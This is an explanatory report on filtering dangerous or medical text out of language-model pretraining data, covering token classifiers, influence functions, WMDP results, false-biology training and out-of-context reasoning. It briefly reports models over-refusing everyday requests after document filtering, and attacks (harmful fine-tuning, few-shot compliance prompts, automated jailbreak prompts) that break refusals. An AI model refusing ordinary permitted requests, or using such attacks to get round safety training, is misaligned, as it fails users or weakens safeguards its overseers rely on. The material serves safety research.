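### Labelling single tokens

Their classifiers label individual tokens because filtering whole documents works badly when a page mixes medical and other text. About 77% of the documents in their collection contained at least one medical token, so removing all of those documents would have left little to train on. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

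Labelled documents are fairly easy to find or generate, but labels for single tokens are not. Rathi and Radford produced token labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for interpreting what happens inside a language model. When a model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Single numbers in the list rarely mean anything recognisable. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a few features picked from a large dictionary. Because only a few features are active at once, many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as pharmaceutical research.

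Rathi and Radford used a ready-made autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 left.

The method labelled a token as medical if at least two medical features were far more active on it than usual (four standard deviations above their average). It then extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. It could therefore mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only the last word.

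These labels are rough, and running a model of 9 billion parameters over the whole collection would have taken far too much compute. Rathi and Radford therefore used the labels to train a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical. Whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program may depend on the words after it, but most language models read only from left to right. So the team trained two small models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, and fitted a simple classifier to their combined output. This classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on web pages. ModernBERT-Large, a larger model that O'Brien's team used for documents, reached 0.812 on the same task.

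The token classifier's F1 score of 0.894 measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which are sometimes wrong, so it is not evidence of how well a doctor would agree with the classifier. It also cannot be compared with the 0.941 that the team's document classifier achieved, because sorting whole documents is a different task. Despite the lower F1, token filtering reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

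An autoencoder might not have suitable features for a narrow or unusual subject. Rathi and Radford therefore tried a simpler way of labeling, in which Claude labeled whole sentences or documents and each token received the label of the text it came from. Token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse filters. The method could probably work for subjects other than medicine, although someone still has to define what the subject includes.

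### Text about a subject and text that teaches it

All of these filters look for text about a subject, but the developer wants to remove text that makes a model better at something dangerous. These two kinds of text overlap, and it isn't clear by how much.

Some text about a dangerous subject contributes little to the danger. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a study of labelling hazardous sentences instead of deleting them, points out that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect, so keyword rules cannot separate them. A filter that relies on such rules therefore removes harmless text too, though anyone who reads a sample of what it removed can see the mistake.

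The opposite mistake, letting harmful text through, is harder to notice. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text can improve a model's abilities in the forget domain without containing any knowledge of it, and that their classifier would miss such text. Research on where models get their facts suggests that this could happen. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which some of the most influential training examples for a factual answer never stated the fact. They seem to have helped the model learn what sort of answer was likely. For instance, a list of composers and their birthplaces might help a model guess the birthplace of a composer who is not on it.

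Bengio and colleagues observe that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, perhaps because a domain such as virology has its own vocabulary and a narrow behaviour often does not.

Like Chen's team, Rathi and Radford propose selecting text by its estimated effect on the model instead of by its subject.

### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how much a model's output would change if one training example had counted slightly more in training. It does this without retraining the model. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, give the standard formula:

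influence of x on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x is the training example and L(x) is the model's loss on it. f is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer to a virology question. ∇ is the gradient, which measures how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the current parameters.

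The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient ∇L(x) gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts that push into a change in the parameters, which is small in directions where changing them would quickly make the model worse on the rest of its data. Multiplying by ∇f(θ) then gives the resulting change in the output.

A hypothetical model has one parameter, with H = 2 and ∇f = 3. For a training example x, ∇L(x) = −4, so raising the parameter lowers the loss on that example. The example's influence on f is −3 × ½ × (−4) = 6. Removing it from a training set of 1,000 examples would change its weight by −1/1,000, so f would fall by about 0.006.

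For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion rows and a billion columns, so nobody can compute its inverse exactly. Researchers use approximations, but these are still slow. Coalson's team reports that scoring a billion tokens with a model of that size takes 145 hours on one specialised chip. They reduced this to 7.5 hours by using a model with 160 million parameters and some shortcuts. At that rate, scoring the 500 billion pretraining tokens in *Deep Ignorance* would take 3,750 chip-hours, or about a quarter of the time it took to train one of the models, compared with less than 1% for O'Brien's filter.

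The approximations are also inaccurate. In *Bergson*, a software library for this kind of analysis, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 and then retrained it 400 times to compare predicted effects with real ones. They scored each method by correlation, where 1 would mean that it ranked the effects perfectly.

| Method | How it works | Correlation with real effects |
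|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Traces the effect back through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function on the finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

TrackStar is the most practical of these methods for very large collections but the least accurate. MAGIC is excellent, but it needs the saved steps of a training run, which the developers of most open-weight models don't release. In practice, outsiders can use it only for fine-tuning they do themselves.

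### Choosing data by influence

Coalson and colleagues tested whether influence scores can pick out the text that makes a model toxic. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens, scored every document, removed the most influential ones and trained again. The results were poor. Removing up to 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity on ordinary text by 21%.

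The team found that many documents had high influence scores because of punctuation and words such as "the", and that a single score for a long document hid short toxic passages. They therefore scored individual tokens, subtracted each token's influence on harmless text, and selected about 2% of all tokens. They also trained the model to give those tokens a low probability, which goes further than removing them. Toxicity fell by a factor of up to ten. Some of this reduction must be due to the added training step, so the result is weaker evidence that influence scores would make a good filter. The result also concerns toxicity, which is a propensity rather than a capability.

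Quirke's team studied something closer to a dangerous capability. They fine-tuned one of O'Brien's filtered models on 130 million tokens, most of them from the WMDP papers, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on the WMDP biology questions. They then retrained the model without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. Its loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

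The influence scores beat random choice, which shows that they identify tokens that matter. However, the team did not compare them with a topic classifier, which would also have beaten random choice. Most of the text was already about the forget domain, so the experiment could not show whether influence scores find text that looks innocuous but has harmful effects.

A more direct comparison comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. Quirke and colleagues describe earlier work in which filtering by influence reduced this misalignment at least as well as WildGuard, a leading classifier of harmful text. The result is encouraging, but it again concerns a propensity and fine-tuning, which uses little data.

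Other researchers are trying to make the method work on larger models and collections. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) covers a study that searched 160 billion tokens for the examples that most influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) builds on a compression technique that researchers have applied to models with 70 billion parameters, and scores each document by how closely its gradient matches those of a target set. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small model to imitate influence rankings with less compute. It also cites evidence that simpler methods based on a model's internal activations can choose training data better at larger scales.

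Reducing the compute needed to score each document would not solve the problem of repeated information. If two documents contain the same dangerous fact, both can have a low score, even though removing both would keep the model from learning it. A filter removes millions of documents together, and the sum of their separate scores can be far from the combined effect. *GRASP* (2026) tries to predict the effect of changing groups of examples, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

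Matlin and colleagues consider it an open question whether selection by influence can outperform low-compute token classifiers, such as Rathi and Radford's, when both use the same total compute. They suggest using influence scores to discover what kind of text matters, then training a low-compute classifier to find more of it. This also seems the most practical way to use influence scores for dangerous capabilities, because a developer could score only a sample and then run the classifier on the whole collection.

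Matlin's team notes that influence scores provide little information about a task if the model does hardly better than chance on it. This probably rules out most of the models small enough for scoring to be practical. A developer may therefore have to train a model that has a dangerous capability before finding out which text builds it.

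## What removing dangerous text does to language models

Anthropic's two-step filter scored well on labelled documents, but a filter can do that and still make no difference to a model. Training models on the filtered text and testing what they know gives better evidence of a filter's effect.

### Withholding biology from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues used a more scientific annealing mixture than usual so that their baseline would know enough biology for a loss to be noticeable. Half of the mixture was web pages that were not in the pretraining data, and a fifth was instructions and answered questions. The rest included academic and encyclopaedic text.

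The team could apply the word list alone, or the word list followed by the classifier, in each of the two training stages. This gave four filtered models and a baseline. The table shows their accuracy, in per cent, on the two repaired versions of the WMDP biology test and on four general tests. The general tests are MMLU, PIQA (physical common sense), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene).

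| Filter in pretraining / annealing | 868 questions | Cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 |
| Word list / word list ("strong filter") | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 |
| Word list / word list and classifier ("weak filter") | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 |
| Word list and classifier / the same | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 |
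| Word list and classifier / word list | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 |

All four filters lowered biology scores, by 6 to 9 points on the 868 multiple-choice questions and to about the level of random guessing on the cloze version. The four multiple-choice scores are too close to rank the filters, because they lie within 3 points of each other and each has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Using the classifier to return harmless documents to the training data therefore did not measurably reduce safety.

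The general tests show little damage. PIQA and HellaSwag scores hardly changed. MMLU scores fell by about 1.7 points in both models annealed with the word list alone, and by 0.1 and 1.0 points in the other two, so removing that much scientific text late in training may do a little harm. MMLU includes some virology questions, on which the filtering is meant to lower scores. The seven-point rise on LAMBADA with the weak filter is probably mostly noise, since the same paper elsewhere reports a baseline score of 51.87% on that test.

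The filters had an even larger effect on the 405 questions that stronger models had guessed from the options alone. The baseline got 73% of these right, compared with 57% for the weak filter and 49% for the strong one. Ruling out the wrong options probably takes some biology, which the filtered models lacked. Removing biology should have made little difference if guessing depended only on superficial clues, such as the length of an answer. The filtered models may also have had less practice with biology exams, although extra practice on general exam questions did not close the gap on the other 868 questions.

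Filtering limits what a model remembers, but the model can still use information given in the prompt. O'Brien's team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 difficult questions based on the abstracts of papers from the WMDP collection. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models and the baseline both answered well. The team also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the cloze version. Unlike filtering, it also stopped models from using the abstracts.

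The team argue that a model adds little if someone has to find the right paper for it, because that person could read the paper themselves. This argument is more convincing for experts than for beginners, who might need the model to explain the paper. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could even benefit from the limitation, by training one filtered model and giving only trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers.

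### Why Anthropic's effect looks smaller

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a filter that targeted text about weapons of mass destruction. They describe the size of their paired models only as "medium". They repeated the experiment at several filter thresholds, which let them plot how much useful ability a model loses for each reduction in its WMDP score.

The trade-off was favourable. Filtering did no clear harm to useful abilities outside mathematics, where the results were noisy, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others. Adding a second filter, which removed documents that mentioned many names from a list of hazardous items, did not consistently improve the trade-off, perhaps because the classifier had already caught most of those documents.

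At the threshold the team selected, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop equal to a third of the gap between the baseline and chance. The team appears to have chosen this threshold after seeing results for several. The best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck, so the drop may slightly overstate the effect.

Anthropic's filter lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, much less than the filters in *Deep Ignorance*, mostly because Anthropic's unfiltered model scored closer to chance. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strong filter lowered accuracy on the full set of biology questions from 52.8% to 39.9%, and the weak filter lowered it to 41.2%. Anthropic's unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, so even a perfect filter could not have matched the strong filter's drop of 12.9 points. The strong filter removed 46% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, the weak filter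 removed 42%, and Anthropic's filter removed 33%, with a margin of error that extends up to 41%.

The filters may account for some of the remaining difference. Chen's team removed a document only if its harmfulness score was above 0.939, while O'Brien's team used a threshold of 0.0105. Scores from different classifiers are not directly comparable, but Chen's high threshold suggests that the filter removed only clear cases. Chen's team do not report what share of their documents they removed. Their classifier also learned from a general definition of harmful content, so it probably matched the test less closely than a word list drawn from the WMDP papers.

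The tests differed too. Anthropic's filter covered four kinds of weapon, and the team do not specify which WMDP questions they used, nor did they remove the guessable ones. Their baseline model scored lower than always choosing the longest answer does on the biology questions, so it is hard to tell how much of its small lead over chance came from knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that filtering lowers WMDP scores, but not of how much knowledge a similar filter would remove from a model that knows the subject well.

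### Removing tokens instead of documents

Both teams removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford tested whether removing only the relevant tokens does less damage to models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Medicine was the subject they wanted the models to forget, and biology was the subject most at risk of being damaged. They filtered out between 3% and 50% of all tokens, trained models of 521 million parameters on the remaining text, and measured the models' loss on medical and biology papers.

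At the same loss on medical papers, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology papers than document filtering did. The comparison is fair because the amount of filtered text was varied. At a single setting, one method might have had a lower loss on biology papers only because it removed less medical text.

The team then trained models of 1.8 billion parameters and tested both versions of token filtering. Masking leaves the medical tokens out of the loss, and removal also blanks them out of the text. Masking keeps sentences intact, which helps the model learn from the harmless words around the medical ones, but the model can still learn something about a medical word by using it as context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

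The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the United States medical licensing exam. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on the American exam and on MMLU's medical subjects. It slightly reduced biology scores and had no observed effect on other sciences or the humanities.

Written answers to common health questions showed a larger difference between the methods. The token-filtered models were correct at most a tenth as often as the baseline, while document filtering reduced accuracy less. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models wrote about temperature, apparently because they had learned "cold" mainly as the opposite of hot.

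These models lacked even basic medical knowledge, which is a stronger result than a low exam score. But they were also small and had little general knowledge to reason from. A more capable model might work out a sensible answer from biology. A developer worried about weapons also would not want a filter that removes first aid.

When filtering starts also matters. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made token masking about ten times less effective, measured by compute slowdown. A developer who filters only the last, high-quality stage of training should therefore expect much less benefit than one who filters from the start.

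### Training on false biology

If withholding true information helps, adding false information might help more. An attacker would then have to correct the model's mistakes as well as fill its gaps. Anthropic researchers had already changed what models treat as true by training them on invented documents, so O'Brien and colleagues tried the same method with biology.

The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. The subtle version changed names, numbers and technical terms so that a non-expert would not notice. The crude version kept each paper's subject but replaced its content with muddled school biology. In the example they gave Claude, the anthrax bacterium becomes a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus". They then added one of the two versions to the annealing text of a model trained with the strong filter.

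Neither version was clearly better than filtering alone. Models trained on the false documents learned slightly more slowly when the team later trained them on the real papers, but only as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, adding false documents raised biology scores more often than it lowered them.

The team did not expect this result, because false biology should not teach a model true facts. They suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biological language, which made it easier to exploit shortcuts in the test. The rewritten papers may also have been too inconsistent to create false beliefs. Claude changed each one separately, so they could contradict each other and shared only their vocabulary. A consistent set of falsehoods might work better, but it would take more effort to write and could mislead people who ask harmless questions.

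### Why toxic text gives different results

Filtering reduces toxic writing in a model that has had no post-training. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing toxic text that made up about 9% of a large collection lowered a combined measure of toxic output by 18%, but also made the model about 1% worse at recognising toxic text. This loss is small, but later studies suggest it can matter once developers try to correct a model's behaviour.

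Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that made WMDP, tested this directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about a billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, with the posts making up as much as 25% of the total. They trained each model twice with different random seeds.

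As expected, more 4chan text made the models more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove. The team used a method called steering, which finds a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic text and pushes the model away from that pattern as it writes. The table compares toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for one set of test prompts. Preference training, in the last row, is a common post-training method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

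| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The steered models were least toxic when trained with about 10% 4chan text, and became more toxic above that share. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing one disturbs the others. Their measurements support this only modestly, since simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity were about one percentage point better at detecting toxicity in the model trained with 25% 4chan text. Strong steering also made the model trained with 10% 4chan text worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23.

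The team also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to make them comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with 4chan text and 46% against the one trained without it. The test used only 200 requests, so the gap could be due to chance.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. They trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on all the pages and another only on pages that scored 0. Both models then had safety training, followed by a little further training on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals. After this, the model trained on all the pages complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model trained only on pages that scored 0 complied with 43.8%.

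Adding text worked better than removing it. Compliance fell to 33.6% when the training data included harmful pages that a language model had rewritten with explanations and warnings. Invented conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and essays on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar benefit from adding invented documents, with no clear need to filter the rest of the data for the same purpose. Pretraining text can therefore change a model's propensities, even if deleting harmful examples is a poor way to do it.

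### Can knowledge be filtered when propensities cannot?

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained on harmful material to learn how to respond to it. But removing virology text did not backfire, so the conclusion does not hold for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit it to propensities, which, unlike virology, do not require precise knowledge.

They tested part of this idea by attacking two of Maini's models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Further training on harmful answers broke down the filtered model's refusals almost as easily as the unfiltered model's. Prompts containing a few examples of compliance worked considerably better on the filtered model. This fits the explanation, because a few examples can show a model that it should comply but cannot teach it virology.

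However, the test covers only propensities, and only in one pair of small models. The contrast with biology comes from separate experiments that also differ in model size, filter and post-training. A biology exam measures whether a model knows an answer, while a compliance test mostly measures whether it tries to give one. None of the experiments described here filtered out text on a single subject and then measured both knowledge and compliance in the same models.

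The explanation also combines two properties, precision and rarity, that could have separate effects. Virology is precise, rare in ordinary text and has its own vocabulary, while rudeness is imprecise, common and expressed in everyday words. A better test would use precise knowledge that is spread widely through the training data, such as programming, or a propensity that appears in only a few documents.

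Filtering reduced toxic output by 18% in *A Pretrainer's Guide*. The evidence suggests that filtering can weaken a propensity, but that a few examples can bring it back. Restoring missing knowledge takes far more material, because the material has to contain the facts themselves.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A model without medical knowledge might fail to recognise medical questions, and so might answer them with dangerous nonsense instead of refusing. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer everyday requests normally. They repeated this training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

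The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, but did not refuse everyday requests notably more often. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the baseline. The model trained with document filtering did badly because it refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal makes refusal easier because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, and medical terms are unfamiliar. This would also explain why toxicity is different, since clean text still contains most of the words in a toxic sentence, only in harmless contexts. Their suggestion doesn't explain why document filtering did worse than no filtering. Perhaps the documents left after filtering contained enough stray medical words to make them familiar to the model,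 but too few for it to learn that they belong together.

Relying on unfamiliarity to trigger refusals can make it harder to refuse selectively. In the smallest models tested, which had 61 million parameters, token filtering hardly affected how well a simple classifier could tell medical text from other text using the model's internal activity, but it made the classifier much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it harder to make it refuse questions about infectious disease while answering those about neurology.

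## Whether models piece together facts that were removed

A model may still learn a virology fact after a developer deletes every virology paper from its training data. The filter may miss a passing mention of the fact, such as a single sentence in a travel article. Or no remaining document may state the fact, but the model could work it out from hints spread across many of them. A better filter can catch more of the passing mentions. Hints are harder to remove because each one may be innocuous, and deleting them all might require deleting a lot of ordinary science.

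### Stray French in an English model

The standard example of learning from fragments is GPT-2's French. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) collected about 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes of text, and deliberately left out pages that were not in English. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could still translate a little French. A language detector found 10 megabytes of French in the collection, which is one part in 4,000, or very roughly 1.7 million words. Earlier research on machine translation without translated examples had typically used about 500 times as much French text.

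GPT-2's French was poor. BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than a program that replaces each word with its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, which it already wrote well, but the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. GPT-2's prompts included a few translated sentences to show it what to do.

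The kind of fragment probably mattered as well as the amount. Most of the examples that Radford's team printed put a French phrase next to its English meaning. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested how much such text contributes by training models of 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and one other language, with and without the documents that mixed the two. Removing these documents, which made up about 2% of the text, lowered the average BLEU translation score from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only those that contained translations, about a seventh of the documents removed and 0.3% of all training documents, restored most of the lost ability, raising the score to 20.2. Documents that merely switched between languages were five times as common, but putting those back raised the score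 only to 12.4.

*Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) found that language-switching played a larger role. Removing it from the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised perplexity from 40.5 to 66.0. The findings may disagree because perplexity does not measure how well a model translates.

Shao's models had plenty of text in both languages and lacked only the link between them, so they were better placed than GPT-2. They still scored 9.8, either because the filter missed some mixed documents or because the models partly inferred how the two languages match up from how each is used. The experiment can't separate these explanations. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) found a similar pattern in smaller versions of Google's PaLM model. Removing translated sentence pairs lowered scores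 by up to 7.4 points in models with 1 billion parameters but by only 2 to 3 points in models with 8 billion, so the larger models depended less on explicit examples.

Removing every fragment may be impossible. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) searched the text collections used to train several well-known "English" models and found up to 406 million foreign tokens in a single collection. One of the collections had already been filtered by a classifier meant to exclude other languages. For the model RoBERTa, whose training text was 0.78% foreign, skill in a language rose with the amount of that language in the data (correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7). The link was weaker for the other models, and they did not retrain any model without the foreign text. French is much easier to recognise than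 a hazardous sentence in a biology article, so filters for dangerous text probably miss a larger share of their target than language filters do.

Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2's knowledge of French as a reason to filter tokens instead of documents. That is a sensible way to remove fragments, but no filter can find a fact that isn't stated anywhere in the data.

### A model that worked out it was in Paris

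In out-of-context reasoning, a model reaches a conclusion that requires nontrivial reasoning, but none of that reasoning appears in the prompt or the model's written output. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In multi-hop reasoning, a model combines facts it already knows, for example to immediately name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. In inductive reasoning, it infers a pattern from many separate training examples. Either kind could let a model recover a fact that a developer removed from its training data.

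*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate the inductive kind. The team was motivated by a concern about filtering. Even if a developer deletes every statement of a hazardous fact, a model might still infer it from descriptions of standard laboratory work. They tested for this ability in harmless settings.

In their best-known experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances and compass directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One example gave the distance to Sydney as 16,900 km, and no example named the place or its country. The team used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a close neighbour could not reveal the answer, and added noise so that the model could not match the figures to distances it had memorised. They did this for five hidden cities, with 5,045 examples for each.

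The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, and it answered Paris. Over ten training runs and all five cities, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use what they had worked out to pick the local food from a list that included dishes of neighbouring countries, giving the right dish an average probability of 57%. The training data contained no questions of either type.

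The other four tasks used the same approach with different hidden information. The results in the table are for GPT-3.5.

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | The hidden city | Right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but better than chance |
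| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | Its formula | Most simple formulas, few complicated ones |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two functions with no names | Which two of five functions | Poor, but better than chance |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

The coin task is good evidence that the models combined many examples. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The models rarely stated the bias correctly, but those trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "80%" a higher probability than the others did. In 22 of 24 cases, the team could tell from these probabilities which coin a model had trained on.

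To test whether the model had simply memorised the examples and reasoned from them when asked, the team put up to 200 of the same examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked the same questions, without letting it reason in writing. It did worse on all five tasks and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. If the model could not work out the answer from examples in its prompt, it is unlikely to have done so from memory when asked. The inference more likely happened during training, as the parameters adjusted to fit data such as thousands of distances consistent with only one place on Earth.

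The comparison does not show that training is generally a better way to give a model evidence. The fine-tuned models had far more examples, although increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 hardly helped, and the team did not try to find the best prompts. GPT-4, a stronger model, also did better with examples in the prompt.

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team trained both models on. On three of these it was no better at the training task itself, so the gain seems to reflect better inference. Even so, performance varied between runs and with the wording of the question. The team concluded that models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge, which would require much more complex reasoning.

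### Combining facts learned separately

Later experiments found that models can fail to combine facts they have learned when they must answer immediately. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned these facts almost perfectly. Their training also included hundreds of worked examples of combining such facts about other people. But when asked to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance.

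The failure depended on how the models had learned the facts. The models could combine two invented facts that appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and could combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. For example, a model taught that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often identify the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

They also did well on the invented facts when they could write out the steps. This success matters more for filtering than the failure does, because many current models reason in writing before they answer. If a developer deletes a conclusion but leaves both premises in the training data, such a model can recall the premises and combine them as it reasons. Filtering the conclusion would then mainly prevent the model from answering without reasoning first.

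Newer models have also become better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step ones, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. Those scores come from prompts with a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question, which apparently gives the model room for more computation. Without the count, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. There is a small chance that Gemini was reasoning out of sight, because Google does not let users turn its reasoning off. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

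These questions used well-known facts from pretraining. The premises a filter leaves behind would also come from pretraining, so these questions are a better guide to filtering than questions that rely on newly taught facts about Russ and Hay. But Tesla's age at death appears on many web pages, while the premises of an obscure laboratory technique may appear on only a few.

A third kind of inference is from evidence to its source. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned facts about fictional chatbots and could then infer which one had produced a sample of text. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

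### Guessing by family resemblance

All of these experiments fine-tuned or questioned finished models. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, came closer to the conditions of filtering by mixing invented facts with ordinary text during continued pretraining. They made up eight entities, with names such as "ruper", and arranged them in a family tree so that close relatives shared more properties. They then taught the model another property of one entity but never mentioned that property for that entity's closest relative.

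The models gave a higher probability to the relative having the property than to it having properties of more distant entities. This difference disappeared when the team removed the shared properties, which were the only hints about which entities were related. The experiment shows that hints in pretraining text can change the probability a model assigns to something the text never states.

But the models' inferences were guesses by analogy. A model trained on text that describes two viruses as closely related might extend a trait of one to the other, and it would sometimes be wrong. Also, the measure was a difference in probability, which can be large even when the model would rarely produce the missing fact.

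The effect weakened as models grew, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in one family and from 1 billion to 7 billion in another. This seems to conflict with GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. Sobotka's team suggest that larger models memorise each fact quickly and so have less need to learn the categories. They also found that models with more pretraining generalised better. Frontier models have more parameters and more training, so these results do not show which effect would be stronger in them.

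### Why dangerous knowledge may be different

The hints in these experiments were far denser than they would be in a filtered training set. All of the thousands of examples about City 50337 were hints. In Sobotka's experiment, invented facts made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens while the team was adding them. The same share of a 10-trillion-token training set would be 200 to 400 billion tokens.

The examples were also unusually clean. Every distance came with the same label, "City 50337", which marked the examples as being about the same city. The models did poorly on some tasks, including the mixture-of-functions task, which had no such label. Text about a biological technique uses different names for the same thing, mixes relevant details with irrelevant ones and contains mistakes.

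The hidden answers were simple, and in the Paris case the model had already learned in pretraining where the city is and what people eat there. It only had to connect a new label to a familiar place. A model that was never trained on a hazardous technique would have to construct it. The function task is a little closer to that, because models could work out formulas with unusual constants, such as x + 883, but they already knew addition.

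Building a weapon also requires getting many steps right. If a model inferred each of ten missing steps with 56% accuracy, as in the city task, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only 0.3% of the time. A skilled user could correct some of the errors, so this is a rough illustration, not an estimate of risk.

Most of the training was fine-tuning on one narrow task. Treutlein's team point out that pretraining could make it harder for models to infer the removed facts, because the hints are buried in irrelevant text, or easier, because the text is more varied.

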